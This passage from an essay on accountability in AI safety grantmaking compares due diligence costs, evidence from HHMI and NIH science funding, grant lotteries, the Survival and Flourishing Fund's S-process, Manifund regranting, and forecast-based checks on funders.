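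So even on the shorter timeline, an extra month of checking is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of revealing that the grant would achieve nothing, provided the money could do as much good elsewhere. That is not a demanding standard for a new organization with an untested plan. An even smaller chance is enough if the grant might do serious harm, because a funder that discovers the harm later can stop paying but can't undo it.

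These percentages are the same for large and small grants, but extra checking takes up more staff time relative to the grant's size when the grant is small. An investigator who recommends $50 million a year handles about $4 million a month, so an extra month of full-time work on one grant would delay about $4 million in other grants. That is a fortieth of the value of a $160 million grant, but four times the value of a $1 million grant. Coefficient Giving is therefore right to approve small, low-risk grants quickly. Its critics have a better case when it speeds up its largest grants too, and most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for AI safety, biosecurity and related work date from 2026.

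More scrutiny does not always delay a grant. During the six weeks that Coefficient Giving spent investigating Resolution, several outside researchers who had no part in the plan could have looked for reasons to reject it. Some may have done so, but little about the investigation is public. Even if their work had cost $500,000, that would have been about 0.3% of the grant.

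## Would other ways of giving money be more accountable?

Outside reviewers would improve Coefficient Giving's current method, but its staff would still choose grants by judgment. Other funders choose differently. The best evidence on whether this difference matters comes from biology, where two large funders treat similar scientists in nearly opposite ways.

### Patient money in biology

The US National Institutes of Health mostly funds specific projects. A scientist plans experiments years ahead, and a panel of other scientists scores the plan. A typical grant comes up for renewal after three to five years, when the panel is unlikely to forgive failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, funds people instead. Universities nominate scientists, the institute usually appoints them for five years, and they can drop one idea for another without asking permission.

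*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on NIH grants. The Hughes scientists had stronger records even before their appointment, so a simple comparison would have made the institute's funding look more effective than it was. The economists therefore gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier papers, funding, type of laboratory and career stage suggested they were likely Hughes appointees. They then measured how much each group's output changed.

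By this estimate, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Compared with the prize winners, Hughes scientists also published 35% more failures, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before their appointment. Hits-based funders would predict this pattern, and the extra failures make it harder to argue that the institute merely picked stars and took credit for their success.

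The two groups performed similarly for about three years, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that cut off disappointing scientists after two years would have had no evidence of the later gains it was giving up.

The institute dropped 15.5% of its scientists at their first review and 28% of the remainder at their second, so about 39% would lose their places by the end of two terms. A scientist's achievements had little effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. Each scientist submitted only their five best papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of leading researchers from outside the institute's program. Those who lost their places got two more years of funding to wind down or find other support.

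So the study supports tolerating early failure and then having people who did not choose the grantee do a demanding review. Coefficient Giving tolerates early failure and reviews grantees again at renewal, but its own staff usually do that review.

The study has limits that matter for AI safety. The economists could not rule out that the juries were good at spotting scientists who would have branched out anyway. Hughes scientists had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. The institute looked for people who had already produced an important paper without their mentors, so its results are weak evidence about funding newcomers like the students who started MATS. Its reviewers could look at published experiments and citations, whereas someone reviewing a policy group after ten years may still not know if it made anyone safer.

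Still, the comparison should worry critics who want funders to pay only for promised deliverables. The NIH worked roughly that way, and its approach seems to have produced fewer breakthroughs.

### Scores and lotteries

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Azoulay and colleagues introduce their study with this story, but people rarely tell stories about scientists who ignored such advice and failed.

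Their data give a better reason to doubt the panels. From 2003 to 2008, Hughes scientists who applied for NIH grants got worse scores than the prize winners, despite having published more highly cited work. The panels may have disliked unfamiliar ideas, or scientists with secure funding may have put less effort into their applications.

Peer reviewers seem much better at recognizing weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha analyzed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations on average. But Ferric Fang and two colleagues reanalyzed the grants with the best scores and found that the scores were poor predictors of which grants would be most productive.

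If so, a funder could reject the weak proposals, fund any that are clearly outstanding and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some exploratory grants by lottery, after reviewers checked that the proposals were viable and potentially transformative. Drawing lots prevents funders from favoring friends among the proposals in the draw, but reviewers can still favor them when deciding which proposals to include.

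A lottery would also let a funder measure counterfactual impact, which is otherwise very hard. Say an AI safety fund has 120 plausible applicants and funds 40 of them at random. Two years later, half of the winners are doing useful safety research, but so are 30% of the losers, who found other money. The grants probably caused the difference of 20 percentage points, because the groups were chosen at random. With so few people, that difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. The fund would want to repeat the lottery, though even several rounds would reveal little about rare hits.

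A lottery would suit training grants and small research grants best. Funders should not use one to decide on a $160 million organization or any project that might do serious harm, because the small differences reviewers notice could matter a great deal in those cases.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Oliver Habryka, who helped build it, explained it to Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Several recommenders read the applications, and each sets out where their first dollars should go, then the next, and so on over a wide range of budgets. The donor decides how much money each recommender directs, and software then calculates the grants.

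A small example shows how this differs from a committee. Maya and Tom each direct $200,000 and take turns spending $100,000 at a time. None of the three applicants can use more than $200,000. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks each applicant's first and second $100,000 would do.

| Applicant | Maya's values | Tom's values |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, then 6 | 9, then 4 |
| Advocacy group | 0, then 0 | 8, then 5 |
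| Training course | 7, then 3 | 5, then 3 |

Maya gives the first $100,000 to the laboratory. Tom also rated the laboratory highest, but he values its second $100,000 at only 4, so he picks the advocacy group. Maya then funds the course, and Tom gives the advocacy group another $100,000. The advocacy group ends up with $200,000, and the laboratory and the course get $100,000 each.

A committee that averaged their values would have given the laboratory $200,000 and the advocacy group $100,000. The S-process lets one enthusiast back a project that a colleague considers worthless, as Karnofsky wanted from hits-based giving, without putting one person in charge of everything.

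It also rewards dishonesty about how much a funder values a project. If Maya guesses that Tom will pay for the laboratory, she can pretend to value each $100,000 for it at only 5. She funds the course first, Tom funds the laboratory, and Maya adds the laboratory's second $100,000. She gets everything she wanted before plus something she values at 6, and the advocacy group loses half its money.

Habryka's safeguard is that the donor decides last. Before committing any money, the donor can read the recommenders' reasoning, see which grants another $1 million would produce, and give less to anyone who seems to be manipulating the process. A donor who planned to give $2 million can give $200,000 instead, or nothing.

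This process directly addresses the worry that donors must trust an adviser blindly. It partly addresses the worry about insiders, since an applicant has several chances to find a supporter, but the recommenders may know the same people and share the same theory of AI risk. The process also doesn't show whether the grants worked, so a donor who rewards the most persuasive recommender may be rewarding good writing.

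The people who run the process also have a lot of power. Habryka complained that the fund had blocked all "speculation grants" to advocacy organizations. Individuals make these quick grants between the fund's annual rounds. He said that about 25 organizations had been told to expect them, and guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. Chen, who had applied to the fund, called its application the most complicated he had ever seen. Habryka was planning a rival at the time, so he had a reason to dwell on the faults, but rules for combining opinions don't remove the organizers' discretion over who may take part.

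His rival, Lightcone Commons, keeps the simulation and adds a rule for sharing costs. If one donor is giving $3 million in a round and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. Donors can see almost all the evaluations before they commit, and the platform keeps records so they can learn whose recommendations to trust. Donors pay a 5% fee, either on top of their grants or out of them. From that fee, evaluators get 2% of the money that donors choose to send through them. On the $20 million that the fund expected to give in 2026, evaluators would share about $400,000.

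That fee pays for a lot of careful reading, but it also pays evaluators for attracting donors' money, whether or not their advice is right. Lightcone Commons could hold back half of the fee for two years, then pay it according to how accurate the evaluator's forecasts were. Evaluators would then have a reason to admit doubts, even when doing so might lose them a donor.

### Spreading the decisions through regranting

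Regranting gives individuals a budget to grant to others at their own discretion. In 2025, Manifund had 13 regrantors who gave away $2 million. For 2026 it wanted to raise $5 million, enough to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each to start, and to give more to those who made exciting grants. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed.

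Habryka goes further and doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession. He thinks people who only make grants lose touch with the work they judge. In his view, Open Philanthropy used to avoid this because many of its staff also published research, and he complains that nobody at Coefficient Giving now writes the kind of blog that Karnofsky and Carlsmith did. The Howard Hughes panels fit his argument fairly well, since their members were working scientists. But regrantors who work in a field are also likely to be friends, colleagues or rivals of the applicants.

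Regranting reduces dependence on one funder's taste, and regrantors usually publish their reasons. One regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, mentioned working with the nonprofit on some new projects. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, has generally left such ties out of its public grant pages since 2017.

The program's 13 regrantors had separate budgets, but their choices were less independent than that might suggest. Manifund lists 146 grants in its 2025 program, which ran into mid-2026, and eight projects received about $1.1 million of the $2 million. Five regrantors together gave $365,000 to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and one of the five had asked it to apply. Forethought may well have deserved the money, but the regrantors did not find 13 different sets of neglected projects.

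Regranting does least to answer the objection about harm. Suppose 20 regrantors independently consider a dangerous project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 64%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Small budgets limit the damage from most bad grants, but a few thousand dollars could be enough to publish something dangerous. A regranting program could let regrantors fund ordinary long shots freely but require a second opinion on anything that might speed up AI or reveal how to misuse it.

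Topping up the budgets of good regrantors would also provide feedback, if someone can tell which regrantors are good. If Manifund gives larger budgets to people whose grants sound exciting, it will learn who can impress Manifund rather than who chooses good projects. It could instead wait two years and compare the projects each regrantor funded with similar ones they turned down.

Chen also favors having more projects charge for what they do, as another source of feedback. He welcomed the decision to sell tickets to effective altruism conferences, because people's willingness to pay shows that they get something from attending. When Chen suggested that careers advisers could charge employers for each recruit, Habryka warned that the job that does the most good may not pay the adviser the most. Prices are useful evidence about conferences and software, but much less useful for work that mainly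 benefits the public, because the public isn't the customer.

### Checks that leave room for long shots

None of these methods is enough on its own to show whether grants worked. A funder could keep its current way of choosing grants and add some checks, most of which would cost very little.

Before paying a grant, a funder could label it as a long shot or a fairly safe bet, state its chance of success and describe what success would look like. This would take minutes. The probabilities are essential because without them a funder could avoid blame for failures by calling every grant a long shot. With them, a long enough run of failed long shots would count against the funder. The safer bets would have to succeed at the higher rate the funder predicted, and the funder couldn't relabel a failed one as a long shot afterward.

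A funder could publish its forecasts for each grant a year after the grant ends. Grantees might be hurt to learn that their funder gave them a 10% chance, and their opponents might gloat, but the delay would reduce both problems. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025. At two hours of editing per grant, publishing the forecasts for that many would take about a quarter of one employee's year. The worst distortion would come from staff choosing easy questions because they know the public will eventually read their forecasts. The funder could limit this by asking a few standard questions about every grant, such as whether someone outside AI safety will have used the result within two years. It could also give an outside auditor a sealed copy of the forecasts on the day it approves each grant, so that nobody could quietly drop the embarrassing ones.

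**Outsiders could score the forecasts.** Open Philanthropy's investigators usually scored their own. A funder with 1,000 forecasts coming due could pay outsiders $50,000 to score them all, at $50 per forecast, or start with a random 100. If staff had marked 60 of those 100 as true and outsiders agreed on only 48, the published accuracy figures would need a large correction. Outsiders may find it hard to judge confidential or technical results, which would push staff to forecast events that are easy to count. They may also be lenient with a funder who might hire them again, so someone other than the funder should choose them.

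A funder could cheaply get a second forecast by giving an AI system only the written proposal and asking it the same questions as the investigator. One commenter on Chen's questions for grantmakers wrote that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting, and according to Habryka, an AI recommender has taken part in every round of the S-process. If the investigator's forecasts were no more accurate than the AI's after weeks of private conversations, the private information would be worth less than grantmakers think. Much more accurate forecasts would give the funder good evidence for trusting its staff. The system would have to run somewhere secure, and applicants would soon learn to tailor their proposals to it.

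One option is to review a random sample of old grants. Thirty reviews at $10,000 each would cost $300,000, less than a tenth of a percent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. The sample must be random because funders remember their successes and critics look for scandals. If half of all grants met their goals, the share in a sample of 30 would usually fall between about 32% and 68%. That estimate is rough, but far more informative than a list of favorite grants.

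A sample of 30 grants would be nearly useless for finding hits, because if 1% of grants are hits, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none. Reviewers should also examine the largest grants and every grant that the funder claims as a hit, and report those results separately. Grantees who expect a review may spend time polishing whatever reviewers can see, so the funder should draw the sample only after the grants have ended. Outsiders could draw their own sample without permission from Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources, though it can't include grants that funders have kept private.

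A funder could publish its reasons for every grant above $20 million, including the best argument against the grant and what would count as failure. If an investigator who handles $50 million a year spent a week writing this, about $1 million in other grants would have to wait. That delay seems small next to a grant of $20 million, and trivial next to one of $160 million. Staff might split a large grant into smaller ones to avoid the rule, so the threshold should apply to the total a grantee receives within a year. A more serious risk, which Karnofsky feared, is that staff would avoid good grants that are hard to explain. This would be a real loss for small, unusual grants, but the rule would exempt them. If a funder can't explain in a few pages why an organization should get $20 million, it probably needs more time to think about the grant.

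Unlike these checks, scoring rubrics would constrain which proposals a grantmaker can choose. Labels, forecasts and samples let a grantmaker fund even the strangest proposal, provided that somebody later finds out what became of it. In that respect they resemble the Howard Hughes reviews.

### If the money grows tenfold

These choices will matter more if as much AI wealth goes to philanthropy as many people expect. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that the field had received less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and suggests it could soon receive that much every year.

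Much of this depends on Anthropic's shares. At the record $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock market debut, the co-founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, but the Associated Press reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Berger's $40 billion a year comes from a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. As Stan explains, Ransohoff added the assets of the OpenAI Foundation to what Anthropic's founders and employees might give, got about $370 billion, and assumed that 10% of it would be paid out each year. AI safety would get only some of the resulting $37 billion.

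Chen's questions for grantmakers, published in November 2026, began with the possibility of a crash. The 80% fall he asked about would cut Ransohoff's figure to about $7 billion a year. Funders who had spent freely during the boom would then have to decide quickly which grantees to keep. Without good records of what each had achieved, they would probably keep the ones they knew best.

The methods also differ in how well they scale. Giving away $5 billion a year would take 25,000 regrantors at $200,000 each, or about 170 full-time grantmakers at $30 million each, which is several times the 30 to 60 who do the job now. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) wants more people to join the profession and says that funders such as Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting organizations and careers that wouldn't otherwise exist. If he is right, random samples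 and lotteries would be good ways to show this to donors who have never met a grantmaker.

Regranting and lotteries make more sense for finding new people, with professionals or a panel taking over once a project needs millions. A project would then face a new set of judges each time it asked for much more money, as startups do. This would help only if the judges were independent, which having more donors doesn't guarantee. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's appeal for new staff, says the organization is advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

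Abundant money could also weaken accountability, because a strong organization with several offers can turn down a funder who asks for forecasts, outside reviews and a public explanation, and take the same amount from one who doesn't. A funder who is alone in requiring these checks might lose some of its best grantees. Donors are better placed to insist on them. Habryka believes that Moskovitz came to trust GiveWell with much larger sums partly because it had let people follow its reasoning and check its evidence. Anthropic's employees have until spring to ask for the same openness from anyone who offers to give their money away.
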